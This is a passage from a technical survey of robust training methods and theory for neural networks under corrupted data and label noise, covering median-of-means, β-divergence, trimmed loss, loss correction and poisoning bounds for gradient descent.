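Huang and Lederer's only theorem is that the algorithm converges if some parameters make the objective zero. Two identical networks always make it zero, so the condition as written always holds. Their discussion suggests that they meant to require a network that fits the data perfectly, but on corrupted data such a network may fit the outliers too. The theorem does not show that the algorithm reaches the min-max solution, and it does not bound the risk on clean data or the sensitivity to contamination.

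The evidence for DeepMoM is therefore experimental. In one simulation, Huang and Lederer generated 1,000 examples with 50 features from a random network. They trained on half of them, after replacing the noise in some with values three to five times the largest clean output. The table gives the mean squared distance from the true function, relative to DeepMoM's on clean data.

| Corrupted share | DeepMoM | Absolute loss | Huber loss | Squared loss |
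|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.58 | 1.29 | 1.60 |
| 5% | 1.22 | 12.09 | 7.36 | 17.42 |
| 15% | 1.48 | 26.81 | 33.69 | 72.21 |
| 25% | 2.47 | 80.34 | 68.76 | 121.58 |

The gap is large, but the comparison favours DeepMoM. Huang and Lederer report results for the number of blocks that gave the lowest test error, a choice nobody could make in practice. They tuned the Huber threshold in the same way, but the smallest value they tried was the 75th percentile of the absolute responses. A smaller threshold might have helped, but absolute loss, which behaves like Huber loss with a very small threshold, did about as badly.

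DeepMoM's advantage was much smaller when the inputs were noisy than when the responses contained outliers. At 25% corruption, the relative errors were 1.37 for DeepMoM, 1.66 for absolute loss and 1.75 for squared loss. In a ten-layer network with very heavy-tailed noise (Student t with one degree of freedom), Huber loss had a lower error than DeepMoM, 1.81 against 1.99, which contradicts the captions' claim that DeepMoM has the lowest error in every setting.

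Huang and Lederer also trained classifiers on a two-dimensional dataset of five spirals. With 5%, 15% and 25% of labels wrong, DeepMoM reached accuracies of 95.2%, 88.0% and 85.6%, compared with 94.2%, 79.6% and 73.2% for cross-entropy. The clean-majority argument cannot explain the two larger gains. At 15%, a typical batch held at least 11 wrong labels, so guaranteeing a clean majority of blocks would take at least 23 blocks, but they tried at most 11.

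Huang and Lederer tested DeepMoM on 2,597 real microRNA samples from seven types of cancer, without adding any corruption. DeepMoM classified 91.5% correctly, and an ordinary network classified 78.1% correctly. They chose the number of blocks by cross-validation on the whole dataset, which included the samples they used to measure accuracy.

### β-divergence training

Median-of-means training ignores whole blocks at a time. Ghosh and Jana (2026), in *Provably robust learning of regression neural networks using β-divergences*, instead give each example a weight that depends on its residual. Their method, rRNet, fits a network together with the noise level σ. It minimises an estimate of the β-divergence, a measure of distance between the distribution of the data and that of the model. For Gaussian noise the objective is, up to an additive constant,

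$$\frac{1}{(\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma)^{\beta}}\left[\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\beta}}-\frac{1+\beta}{\beta}\cdot\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e^{-\beta r_i^2/(2\sigma^2)}\right],$$

where $r_i$ is the residual of example i and β lies between 0 and 1. As β approaches 0, training becomes least squares.

The gradient multiplies each residual $r_i$ by the weight $w_i=e^{-\beta r_i^2/(2\sigma^2)}$. With β = 0.5 and σ = 200 euros, a flat whose prediction is off by 200 euros has weight 0.78. At 600 euros the weight is 0.11, and at 1,000 euros it is 0.002. A flat's influence on the gradient, its residual times its weight, peaks at σ/√β, or 283 euros, and then falls towards zero, whereas under Huber loss it stays constant beyond the threshold.

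The algorithm alternates between updating the network with σ fixed and finding the best σ with the network fixed. For the second step, Ghosh and Jana also offer a simple formula, but the printed version contains a mistake. It should read

$$\sigma^2=\frac{\sum_i w_ir_i^2}{\sum_i w_i-n\beta/(1+\beta)^{3/2}},$$

whereas the paper has 1 + β without the power 3/2. With β = 1, one update from the correct σ would then return a value about 31% too large. Their experiments used a numerical optimiser instead, so the mistake does not affect the results.

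Ghosh and Jana prove a convergence theorem for their algorithm. If every network update lowers the objective sufficiently and every σ update is exact, the objective never rises and any limit point is stationary, meaning that the gradient (or a generalised gradient at kinks) is zero there. Full gradient steps of a suitable size meet the condition on network updates. In their experiments they used the stochastic optimiser Adam, but they leave its detailed analysis to later work.

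A stationary point can also be a bad solution. In the toy example with σ held at 2, predicting 1,000 for all nine flats fits the one flat labelled 1,000 and gives the other eight almost no weight. The gradient is then nearly zero, so training would stay there.

### Influence functions and breakdown points

The robustness theorems for rRNet describe the global minimiser of the objective with unlimited data. One uses the influence function, which measures how fast an estimate moves when an infinitesimal share of contamination appears at a chosen value. Add a share ε of examples with residual r, and the influence function is the derivative of the estimate with respect to ε at ε = 0. For the mean it is simply r, which has no limit. For a constant prediction under Gaussian noise, Ghosh and Jana's formula reduces to

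$$\mathrm{IF}(r)=(1+\beta)^{3/2}\,r\,e^{-\beta r^2/(2\sigma^2)} .$$

With β = 0.5, the influence function never exceeds 1.58σ. To a first approximation, 1% contamination can therefore shift the prediction by at most 3.2 euros when σ is 200 euros, compared with 2.5 euros for the median.

Ghosh and Jana show that a corrupted response has bounded influence for every β above 0, including in ReLU networks. If contamination can occur at any of the training inputs, they also need the network's gradient with respect to its weights to be bounded. Under least squares, the influence is unbounded. However, the influence function is a derivative, so bounding it does not limit the damage from 10% or 20% contamination.

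The breakdown point is the largest share of contamination under which predictions and σ stay finite no matter where the bad data lie. Ghosh and Jana state that it is 50% for 0 < β ≤ 1 and 0% for least squares. They assume that the contaminating distributions have densities and move off to infinity.

This theorem needs a further condition, because it can fail when the fakes are tightly clustered. Suppose genuine rents have a standard deviation of 200 euros and 40% of the data are fakes with a standard deviation of 10 euros around some enormous rent. With β = 0.5, and leaving out the common factor $(2\pi)^{-\beta/2}$, the lowest value of the objective is about −0.071 at the fakes and −0.047 at the genuine rents. The global minimiser therefore fits the fakes, and its estimate grows without bound as their rent does, even though they make up less than 50% of the data. A minimum σ well above 10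 euros would block this attack, but the experiments allowed σ to fall to 0.001.

The theorem also assumes that the same share of data is contaminated for every type of flat, so it does not cover an adversary who puts all the fakes in one rare type. A finite breakdown bound still permits large errors, so none of these results limits the risk on clean data.

### Simulated errors at each contamination level

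Ghosh and Jana ran 1,000 repetitions for each of seven target functions. The table gives the mean squared error on clean test data, multiplied by 1,000, for two of them. The Doppler curve is an oscillating function of one feature, and the contamination adds errors centred at 2, whereas the normal noise has standard deviation 0.1. The bumps are a smooth function of two features, and the contamination replaces both features and responses.

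| Target and training method | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doppler: least squares | 12.6 | 70.2 | 201.3 | 410.2 |
| Doppler: Huber | 13.1 | 14.9 | 24.3 | 66.7 |
| Doppler: Tukey | 13.2 | 13.0 | 13.7 | 18.1 |
| Doppler: rRNet, β = 0.1 | 12.7 | 13.2 | 115.6 | 314.8 |
| Doppler: rRNet, β = 0.3 | 13.1 | 13.3 | 13.5 | 14.0 |
| Bumps: least squares | 4.8 | 56.2 | 133.5 | 230.0 |
| Bumps: Huber | 4.4 | 48.2 | 121.0 | 224.4 |
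| Bumps: Tukey | 6.6 | 4.6 | 5.8 | 12.6 |
| Bumps: rRNet, β = 0.1 | 4.2 | 4.5 | 5.1 | 91.3 |
| Bumps: rRNet, β = 0.3 | 4.5 | 5.3 | 6.5 | 8.0 |

Noise in the test responses accounts for 10 of each Doppler figure. At 30% contamination, rRNet with β = 0.3 adds only 4 to this, while Huber loss adds 57. Huber loss hardly improves on least squares for the bumps function, where the features are also corrupted. Tukey's loss, which failed throughout Shen and colleagues' simulations, comes close to rRNet here.

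The results depend heavily on β. For the Doppler curve, β = 0.1 works at 10% contamination but fails at 20%, while β = 1 raises the error on clean data from 12.6 to 16.4. The office would not know its contamination level, but it could choose β by cross-validation after discarding the largest 20% of test errors, as Ghosh and Jana suggest.

The rRNet experiments also use this trimmed error on three real datasets. On concrete strength, it was 14.0 for least squares, 12.4 for Huber loss and 10.9 for rRNet with β = 0.5. The trimmed error is not an estimate of clean risk, because it leaves out the fifth of the test examples with the largest errors, whether they are corrupted or merely unusual.

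### Trimmed loss

The simplest way to discount suspicious data is to drop them. Trimmed-loss training keeps a fraction α of the examples and chooses both the model and the examples to make the remaining loss as small as possible:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \min_{|S|=\lfloor\alpha n\rfloor}\ \sum_{i\in S}\ell_i(\theta),$$

where $\ell_i(\theta)$ is the loss on example i. The exact problem is hard even for linear regression with squared loss, and *Computation of Least Trimmed Squares* (2026) still attacks it with branch-and-bound, a systematic search over which examples to keep.

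In *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization*, Shen and Sanghavi (2018) instead alternate between training a model and selecting the examples with the lowest loss for the next round of training. In the toy example, the first fit to all nine rents is their mean, about 120. The rent of 1,000 has by far the largest loss, so it is dropped, and the next fit, to the other eight rents, is 10.4.

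The average loss of the exact minimiser provably approaches that of a target model as n grows, though the result gives no rate. The target is the model that minimises the trimmed loss on the full distribution, so the result applies to clean risk only if that model is also the right one for clean data.

Their second guarantee does cover the alternating algorithm, for linear models with corrupted responses and accurate features. A network qualifies only if training adjusts the last layer and leaves the rest fixed. The share of clean examples must exceed a threshold, and α must be smaller than that share. Then, with high probability, each round satisfies

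$$\|\theta_{t+1}-\theta^*\|\le\kappa_t\,\|\theta_t-\theta^*\|+c_1\sqrt{\kappa_t}\,\sigma+\text{a sampling term},\qquad\kappa_t\le\tfrac12 .$$

Here θ\* is the true parameter vector and σ is the noise level. Because α is below the clean share, the algorithm drops at least as many clean examples as it keeps corrupted ones. Each corrupted example it keeps has a loss no larger than that of any dropped clean example, which limits how far it can shift the fit.

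This bounds the distance from the truth, and hence clean error, for an algorithm that people can run, but the middle term does not shrink as n grows. Shen and Sanghavi confirmed in simulations that more data did not reduce the error when the noise was large.

For full networks, the method relies on an observation that no theorem supports, that networks tend to fit clean examples better than corrupted ones early in training. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, random errors in 30% of the labels reduced accuracy from 90.7% to 73.6%, and trimming raised it to 88.2%. With 70% of labels wrong, trimming raised accuracy from 49.6% to only 64.7%, while training on the clean examples alone gave 85.8%.

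High loss becomes a weaker sign of bad data as training continues, because a large network eventually fits the bad examples too. In a test with planted backdoor images, Shen and Sanghavi filtered out most of those images by stopping the early rounds before training had finished. The filter performed poorly without early stopping.

Trimming also depends on a good estimate of the fraction of clean data. In these experiments, the kept fraction was usually five percentage points below the true clean fraction. On a reduced set of handwritten digits with 70% random label errors, lowering the kept fraction by another ten points cut accuracy from 84.5% to 68.0%, below the 80.9% from training on all the data.

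Choosing the cut-off automatically can also go wrong. In Ghosh and Jana's simulations, trimmed squares with an adaptive cut-off had the same errors as least squares on the Doppler curve, to every reported digit, which suggests that it discarded no data. On the bumps curve with 30% contamination, its error was almost three times that of least squares.

Trimming can work very well with a simpler model and little corruption. *Disciplined Nonlinear Programming* (2026) reports a logistic regression whose test accuracy fell from 99.1% to 89.3% after an adversary flipped 1% of the labels. Trimming 5% of the data brought accuracy back to 98.4% and gave every flipped example a weight of zero. Trimming cannot produce such a recovery when the fakes outnumber the genuine examples of their type, as in the attack on studios. A flexible model then fits the fakes, so the genuine studios have the largest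 losses and are trimmed first.

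## Wrong labels in classification

Random label errors do less damage than planted examples because they rarely outnumber the correct labels on any one type of flat. In the symmetric model, which Angluin and Laird introduced in 1988, each of the housing office's labels (+1 for a rent above the threshold, −1 for one below) flips with a probability η below one half.

Let R be a classifier's clean error rate. The classifier disagrees with the recorded label in two cases: it is wrong and the label is intact, or it is right and the label has flipped. Its error rate on the noisy labels is therefore

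$$\tilde R=R(1-\eta)+(1-R)\eta=\eta+(1-2\eta)R .$$

Since 1 − 2η is positive, the classifier with the lowest clean error also has the lowest noisy error. Subtracting the identity for the best classifier f\* from the identity for f gives

$$R(f)-R(f^*)=\frac{\tilde R(f)-\tilde R(f^*)}{1-2\eta}.$$

At η = 0.4 the divisor 1 − 2η is 0.2, so a bound of c/√n on the noisy excess risk becomes 5c/√n on clean data. Reducing the bound to c/√n again takes 25 times as many records, so 10,000 noisy records give about the same bound as 400 clean ones.

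In general, no method can avoid this need for more data. Suppose either 52% or 48% of the flats in a district are above the threshold. With clean labels, telling the two cases apart takes on the order of 1/0.02² = 2,500 flats. If each label is flipped with probability η = 0.4, the shares labelled as above the threshold become 50.4% and 49.6%, and telling them apart takes on the order of 1/0.004² = 62,500 flats.

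More classes make random errors easier to tolerate, because the wrong labels are spread over several alternatives. Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, derive the identity for k classes, where the factor 1 − 2η becomes 1 − kη/(k−1). With ten classes and η = 0.4, the factor is 0.56, so the same guarantee takes only 3.2 times as much data as clean labels would. The factor stays positive until 90% of the labels are wrong.

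### Why cross-entropy behaves differently

The error rate gives no useful gradient, so networks usually train on cross-entropy, which is −ln u when the network gives probability u to the recorded class. For any loss ℓ, the expected loss after a possible flip is

$$(1-\eta)\,\ell(f,y)+\eta\,\ell(f,-y)=(1-2\eta)\,\ell(f,y)+\eta\big[\ell(f,y)+\ell(f,-y)\big].$$

If the loss counts errors, the bracket always equals 1 and the identity follows. For cross-entropy, the bracket is −ln u − ln(1−u), which rises from 1.4 at u = 0.5 to 4.6 at u = 0.99, so label flips add a penalty on confident predictions.

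Suppose the office must choose between two networks. Network A is right about every flat and assigns probability 0.99 to the class it predicts. Network B is right about 90% of flats and assigns probability 0.7 to the class it predicts. The table shows their average losses with clean labels and with η = 0.4. The absolute error is the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted probabilities and the recorded label, which equals 2 − 2u.

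| Network | Cross-entropy, clean | Cross-entropy, noisy | Absolute error, clean | Absolute error, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 1.85 | 0.02 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.94 |

With noisy labels, the worse network has the lower cross-entropy. But if the class of networks also contains a copy of A with its confidence reduced to 0.6, that copy has the lowest cross-entropy, 0.67. *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels* (2021) shows that, in general, the unrestricted minimiser of cross-entropy is the true class probability. Symmetric flips change a probability p to η + (1−2η)p, which is on the same side of one half as p. So with unlimited data and a flexible enough class of networks, they do not change the decisions. Large networks trained on finite data can still fit the flipped labels.

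### Symmetric losses

Ghosh and colleagues call a loss symmetric if its sum over all possible labels is a constant C, whatever the network predicts. The noisy risk is then

$$\tilde R_L(f)=\frac{\eta\,C}{k-1}+\Big(1-\frac{k\eta}{k-1}\Big)R_L(f),$$

so the same function minimises both risks as long as η is below (k−1)/k. Absolute error is symmetric, which is why network A stays ahead in the last column of the table.

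Their paper also says, incorrectly, that the predictions minimising absolute error equal the class probabilities. The minimiser gives all the probability to the most likely class, as *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels* derives for two classes. The theorem on label flips does not depend on the incorrect claim.

Ghosh and colleagues trained networks on data with symmetric label errors and measured accuracy on clean test data. The table gives averages over six runs.

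| Dataset and loss | 0% wrong | 30% wrong | 60% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits: cross-entropy | 99.4% | 91.4% | 58.9% |
| MNIST digits: absolute error | 99.2% | 98.9% | 98.0% |
| CIFAR-10 photos: cross-entropy | 78.1% | 56.0% | 30.8% |
| CIFAR-10 photos: absolute error | 78.1% | 70.1% | 53.3% |

On CIFAR-10, training with absolute error still loses 25 points of accuracy at 60% label noise. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns the exact minimiser with unlimited data. At that noise level, the finite-sample bound for ten classes is three times as large as with clean labels.

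Absolute error is also hard to train with. Its gradient with respect to the recorded class's score is 2u times that of cross-entropy, where u is the probability the network gives that class. If the network starts by giving each of ten classes probability 0.1, the gradient is one fifth as large; with 100 equally likely classes, it is one fiftieth as large. This factor reduces the effect of flipped labels, which usually have low u, but it also slows learning on hard examples with correct labels. *Asymmetric Loss Functions for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) notes that symmetric losses usually underfit and proposes a wider family that includes them. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) gives a general method for making non-symmetric losses symmetric, with promising results on artificial and natural label errors.

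### Correcting the loss with a known flip matrix

If the office knows the flip rate, it can keep its original loss and undo the noise on average. For symmetric flips, van Rooyen and Williamson use the corrected loss

$$\ell_{\rm corr}(f,y)=\frac{(1-\eta)\,\ell(f,y)-\eta\,\ell(f,-y)}{1-2\eta}.$$

The corrected loss, averaged over the possible flips, equals the clean loss. For network A at η = 0.4, the corrected cross-entropy is −9.2 when the recorded label agrees with the prediction and 13.8 when it does not. The weighted average is 0.01, as on clean data, but individual values now vary widely.

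The same construction works for any corruption matrix T with a left inverse, including those that erase some labels or record several candidates. The corrected losses are linear combinations of the original ones, with coefficients from the inverse. The largest sum of absolute coefficients is the maximum factor by which the loss can grow. For symmetric flips this factor is 1/(1−2η), which grows without bound as T approaches a singular matrix.

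| Flip rate | Inflation of the loss | Data needed for the same 1/√n bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.25 | 1.6 times |
| 30% | 2.5 | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 5 | 25 times |
| 45% | 10 | 100 times |
| 49% | 50 | 2,500 times |

When the loss counts errors and η = 0.4, the corrected loss takes the values −2 and 3. Van Rooyen and Williamson's own bound for a finite class scales with the largest absolute value, 3, which suggests nine times the data. But the corrected loss has a range of 5, compared with 1 for the clean loss, and comparing ranges again gives a factor of 25. Their lower bound implies a factor of at least five, and they leave open whether the upper or the lower bound is loose. For symmetric binary flips, the district example suggests that the lower bound is the loose one.

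Errors in the assumed flip rate also matter more when the matrix of flip rates is close to singular. If the true rate is 10% and the office assumes 15%, their bound on the change in the corrected loss is 0.18 times the largest original loss. If the true rate is 40% and the office assumes 45%, the bound is five times that loss. They suggest estimating the rate from a small clean sample, or from the noisy data under extra assumptions.

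Correction is most useful when the flip rate depends on the class. Suppose a clerk mislabels 40% of the flats above the threshold and none of those below. A flat with a 70% chance of being above the threshold then has a "+1" label only 42% of the time, so the best classifier for the noisy labels wrongly predicts "-1". The corrected loss, which divides by one minus the sum of the two flip rates (here 0.6), restores the right decision.

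Van Rooyen and Williamson show that a broad family of losses stays convex in the network's score after correction for wrong labels, but a convex loss can still be unbounded below. If a large network fits every recorded label with growing confidence, the corrected cross-entropy falls towards minus infinity. Their risk bound requires a bounded loss, so applying it to cross-entropy would require capping the network's scores.

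### Flips that depend on the input

Human labellers make more mistakes on some inputs than on others. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, measure the damage at each input by its relative signal strength. With p(x) the probability of a clean label +1 and $\tilde p(x)$ the probability of a noisy one, it is

$$M(x)=\max\Big\{\frac{\tilde p(x)-\frac12}{p(x)-\frac12},\,0\Big\}.$$

Symmetric flips give M = 1 − 2η everywhere. With the clerk who makes errors in only one direction, M is 0.1 for a flat with a 90% chance of being above the threshold and 0 for a flat with a 70% chance.

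For any threshold κ > 0, the clean excess risk over the best possible classifier satisfies

$$\text{clean excess}\le P\big(M(X)\le\kappa\big)+\frac1\kappa\,\text{noisy excess}.$$

A wrong decision at $x$ adds $|2p(x)-1|$ to the clean excess risk and $|2\tilde p(x)-1|$ to the noisy excess risk. Where $M$ exceeds $\kappa$, the clean term is less than $1/\kappa$ times the noisy term. Elsewhere, the clean term is at most 1.

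Suppose a share m of the market has signal strength at most κ. If the class of classifiers contains the best one for the noisy labels, minimising the noisy error rate gives a clean excess of at most m plus a term of order $\sqrt{V/n}/\kappa$, up to logarithms, where V measures the capacity of the class. For binary classification, Zhu and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee less than m/2 plus a term of order $1/(\kappa\sqrt n)$. They conclude that ignoring the noise is nearly optimal, although their stated lower bound does not contain V.

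Their conclusion applies to a learner who knows only m and κ about the noise. An office that knew the one-sided clerk's flip rates could correct the loss and remove an error that would remain if it ignored the noise. Im and Grigas (2023) had reached a similar conclusion in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, with a lower bound proportional to the noise level.

Zhu and colleagues also found exactly when noise leaves the best decision unchanged for every clean distribution. At each input, the errors must be spread evenly over the wrong classes, and the correct label must remain more likely than any wrong one. The error rate may vary between inputs. If the features determine the clean label, the errors can be spread unevenly as long as the correct label remains the most common at each input.

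In that case even an adversary may do no more harm than random label noise. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) describes an adversary who is allowed to choose a label only with probability η. Every label is then wrong with probability at most η, so M is at least 1 − 2η everywhere. If the class contains a perfect classifier, the error on clean labels is still at most the excess error on noisy labels divided by 1 − 2η.

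When no classifier is perfect, the adversary can exploit the mistakes of the best one. Suppose the best classifier is wrong about 2% of flats, and a rival is wrong about a different 10%. If the adversary flips 40% of the labels on the rival's 10% and none elsewhere, both classifiers have a noisy error of 6%. The rival's clean error of 10% matches Ghosh and colleagues' upper bound, which divides the best clean error by 1 − 2η, where η is now the largest flip rate.

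*Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise* (2026) settles the best rate when flip rates may also approach one half on a few inputs. Leaving out the failure probability, the noisy excess is of order $(V/n)^{1/(2-\alpha)}$, where α is closer to 1 when inputs with nearly random labels are rarer. If the clean label is always the more likely one, the clean error is at most of order (noisy excess)^α. With V/n = 0.001 and α = 1/2, the noisy excess is about 0.01 but the clean error may be 0.1, ignoring constants. For neural networks, *The Exploration of Error Bounds in Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) adds an approximation term and allows dependent observations.

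### Frozen features on human label errors

Zhu and colleagues tested their advice on CIFAR-N, which replaces the labels of the CIFAR photographs with ones from human annotators. They fitted a logistic regression to fixed features from DINOv2, a network pretrained without labels, and treated the noisy labels as correct. The table compares the regression's accuracy with that of ProMix, the strongest competitor on each of these label sets.

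| Label set | Frozen features, noise ignored | ProMix |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, combined votes | 98.7% | 97.7% |
| CIFAR-10N, worst labels | 95.7% | 96.3% |
| CIFAR-100N | 83.2% | 73.8% |

About 40% of the worst labels are wrong, but Zhu and colleagues estimate that annotators favour the wrong class on at most 4% of the photographs. This would explain how a method that ignores the noise can classify almost 96% of photographs correctly.

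Accuracy in these experiments depended heavily on the quality of the features, so the comparison reflects the use of DINOv2 as much as the effect of label noise. A ResNet-50 trained end to end lost accuracy as the noise increased. In addition, the theorem is about minimising the error rate, while logistic regression minimises cross-entropy.

### Adversarial pairs

Random label flips at a rate of 40% slow learning, but enough data overcomes them. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) points out that many efficient algorithms can be adapted to tolerate any random flip rate bounded away from one half. However, an adversary who supplies whole examples, both features and label, can force some error that no amount of data removes.

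Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, study a model in which each example comes from the adversary with probability ε. Consider two possible rules for the market that disagree only about studios, which make up a share s of it. Under the first rule all studios are above the threshold, and under the second all are below. Whichever rule is true, the adversary always sends a studio with the wrong label. The office then sees correctly labelled studios with probability (1−ε)s and wrongly labelled ones with probability ε. These are equal when

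$$s=\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

As in the two-market argument for expected rents, the data then look the same under both rules, so any label chosen for studios is wrong under one of them. With ε = 0.05, s is 5.3%. Among 10,000 records, about 500 are genuine studios and 500 are fakes, and no method can guarantee an error below 5.3% with probability greater than one half.

On a large sample, the classifier with the fewest training errors nearly reaches this limit. Its corrupted excess risk is close to zero, so the bound on its clean excess risk, for losses between 0 and 1, is also about ε/(1−ε). Kearns and Li prove a weaker guarantee for this classifier that holds only when ε is below a quarter of the target error.

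Learning to a target error s requires many more examples as the noise rate approaches s/(1+s), where learning becomes impossible. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* shows that the number required is on the order of s/Δ² + V/Δ, where Δ is the gap between that limit and the actual noise rate ε, and V is the VC dimension. For s = 6%, ε = 5% and V = 1,000, that is about 150,000 examples, ignoring constants.

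An adversary who can choose which records to alter does twice as much damage. If studios make up 10% of the market, flipping half of their labels alters only 5% of the records and leaves studio labels no more informative than a coin toss. *PAC Learning with Nasty Noise* (1999) proves that no algorithm can guarantee an error below 2ε against such an adversary, and that any class of finite VC dimension can be learned to any error above 2ε. The attack on studios changes only labels, so such an adversary can force the full 2ε without altering any features.

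## Guarantees for networks trained by gradient descent

Most of the bounds so far describe a network with the smallest training loss. For a large network, this doesn't determine which network training will produce. *Provable Generalization of SGD-trained Neural Networks of Any Width* (Frei, Cao and Gu, 2021) cites a result by Brutzkus and colleagues that a one-hidden-layer network can fit any labels on n examples with d features once it has on the order of n/d neurons. For 10,000 flats with ten features, that is about 1,000 neurons. At that size, every network with the fewest training errors reproduces all the wrong labels. The class can also fit any set of random labels, so its Rademacher complexity is close to 1 and the usual bound is useless.

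Some of these networks may still be right about nearly every new flat, while others are wrong about half of them. The initial weights, the step size and when training stops determine which one the housing office gets. Training can also stall far above the minimum, as probably happened with Tukey's loss. A useful theorem for such networks has to describe how the weights change from step to step.

### Poisoning as an error in the gradient

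Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) updates the weights using the gradient of the loss on one example, or a small batch, at a time. A corrupted example can affect training only through that gradient. Wang, Mianjy and Arora (2021), in *Robust Learning for Data Poisoning Attacks*, therefore treat all poisoning as an error ζ in the gradient. At step i, training uses

$$\tilde g_i=\hat g_i+\zeta_i ,$$

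where $\hat g_i$ equals, on average, the gradient of the clean risk F at the current weights.

For a linear classifier with the logistic loss $\ln(1+e^{-yf})$, flipping a label changes the gradient by a vector exactly as long as the feature vector. Moving the features a short distance changes the gradient by at most a constant times that distance.

Suppose F is convex, the weights have norm at most D, the clean gradients have root-mean-square size at most G, and no error is longer than B. After T steps of a suitable size, the average $\bar w$ of the weights satisfies

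$$E[F(\bar w)]-F(w^*)\le\frac{5D(G+B)}{2\sqrt T}+\frac{2D}{T}\sum_{i=1}^T\|\zeta_i\| .$$

The proof tracks the squared distance from the current weights to the best weights w\*. On average, a step of size h reduces this squared distance by at least 2h times the current excess risk, minus two error terms. The first comes from the length of the step and is at most h²(G+B)². The second comes from the gradient error and is at most 4hD‖ζ_i‖, because two allowed weight vectors are at most 2D apart. The squared distance starts at no more than 4D², so the total reduction is at most 4D². Summing over the steps and choosing h gives the theorem.

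With D = G = B = 1 and a single pass over 10,000 records with feature vectors of length 1, 100 wrong labels give a total error of 100, and the two terms are 0.05 and 0.02. With a million records and 1,000 wrong labels, the terms are 0.005 and 0.002. A total error of order √T therefore does not change the rate. If 1% of labels stay wrong as the dataset grows, the second term stays at 0.02, a floor of order ε like the one for capped Lipschitz losses.

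Wang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do better in general by more than a constant factor. A simple case shows why the second term is necessary. Let w lie between −1 and 1, and let the clean risk be either 0.01w or −0.01w. An adversary who can shift every gradient by 0.01 can make the gradient zero in both cases, so the algorithm can't distinguish them. Any w it chooses has an excess risk of at least 0.01 in one of the two cases.

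The theorem assumes that each clean gradient is correct on average given the current weights, which holds when every step uses a fresh example. An adversary who has seen the whole sample can violate this assumption by altering early examples based on later ones. Wang and colleagues allow such an adversary, but their proof for networks also uses a martingale argument that requires the weights at each step not to depend on the next clean example.

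### Two-layer networks and a limit on width

The same paper extends the idea to a ReLU network with m hidden neurons,

$$f(x)=\frac1{\sqrt m}\sum_{s=1}^m a_s\max\{0,w_s^\top x\}.$$

The output signs $a_s=\pm1$ stay at their random starting values, and SGD trains only the hidden weights, which start as standard Gaussian vectors. Inputs have length 1. The loss is not convex in the weights, but if the network is very wide, SGD needs to move each neuron's weights only slightly. Near the starting weights, the network's output is almost linear in the weights, so an argument for linear models nearly applies.

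The linear approximation must also be able to separate the clean classes. Wang and colleagues assume there is a rule $\bar v$ that gives every possible starting vector z a direction of length at most 1, such that almost every clean example satisfies

$$y\,E_z\big[\langle\bar v(z),x\rangle\,\mathbf 1\{z^\top x\ge0\}\big]\ge\gamma .$$

If the neurons move in these directions, an infinitely wide network classifies every example correctly with margin $\gamma$. Data that a linear classifier separates with margin $\gamma_0$ satisfy the condition with $\gamma = \gamma_0/2$, since half of the neurons are active on any input. The condition fails if identical flats can have rents on opposite sides of the threshold.

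The theorem covers three kinds of corruption. In the table, S is the total distance the adversary moves the inputs, and B is the largest distance it moves any one input. All entries omit constants and logarithmic factors.

| Corruption | Limit on the adversary | Upper limit on width | Error bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few inputs move far | B ≤ γ/√d and S ≤ γ²√n | n/(γ⁴S²) | 1/(γ²√n) |
| All inputs move slightly | B ≤ 1/√(md) | 1/(dB²) | 1/(γ²n) |
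| Labels flip at random | flip rate ≤ 1/(γ√n) | see below | 1/(γ²√n) |

In every case the width must also be at least of order 1/γ⁸. The bound applies to the average error of the networks along the training path, not to the error of the final network.

These requirements are demanding. With γ = 0.1, the width must be on the order of 100 million. At that width and with ten features, the second kind of corruption may move each input by at most about 0.00003. For the first kind, even with the unknown constant set to 1, the error bound drops below 1 only at about 70 million examples. The limit on random flips is also much stricter than the noise itself requires, since the flip identity allows any rate below one half with enough data.

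The upper limit on width comes from the proof's estimate of how much poisoning can change the loss. Moving an input by a distance b changes the loss by at most order b√(md), so the estimate gets worse as the width m grows. But at the start of training, the random output signs cancel most of the change, and the typical change does not grow with m. The limit may therefore be an artifact of the proof. For label flips, Wang and colleagues say that the permitted flip rate also limits the width, although the condition in their theorem does not contain m.

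Wang and colleagues trained convolutional networks with widths from 10 to 100,000 on MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. With clean training data, accuracy rose steadily with width, but under all three kinds of poisoning, accuracy on clean test data rose, levelled off and then fell as width increased. They say that their theorems do not prove that very wide networks do worse, and they leave that as an open problem.

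### Adversarial labels at any width

Frei and colleagues avoid both width limits by comparing the network with a linear classifier. Their network has one hidden layer of leaky ReLU neurons, which multiply negative inputs by a small slope α instead of setting them to zero. The output weights again stay fixed, but the hidden weights can have any initial values. SGD uses a new example at each step and minimizes a loss such as cross-entropy.

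Let OPT be the lowest error rate of any linear classifier through the origin, measured on the noisy labels. If the clean labels follow a linear rule, an adversary who flips a share OPT of them, concentrated wherever it likes, produces such a distribution. The features stay intact. Under cross-entropy, at some step of training the expected error rate is at most

$$\frac4\alpha\Big[\mathrm{OPT}+\frac C\gamma\,\mathrm{OPT}\Big(1+\ln\frac1{\mathrm{OPT}}\Big)+\varphi(\gamma)\Big]$$

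for any γ between 0 and 1. Here φ(γ) is the share of inputs within distance γ of the best linear boundary, and C describes how fast the tails of the features decay.

The features must have a finite second moment and tails that decay at least exponentially in every direction. The rate then depends on how many inputs lie near the boundary:

- If the density of the features along every direction is bounded, φ(γ) is at most proportional to γ. Choosing γ = √OPT gives an error of order √OPT, up to a logarithm. Gaussian features satisfy this.
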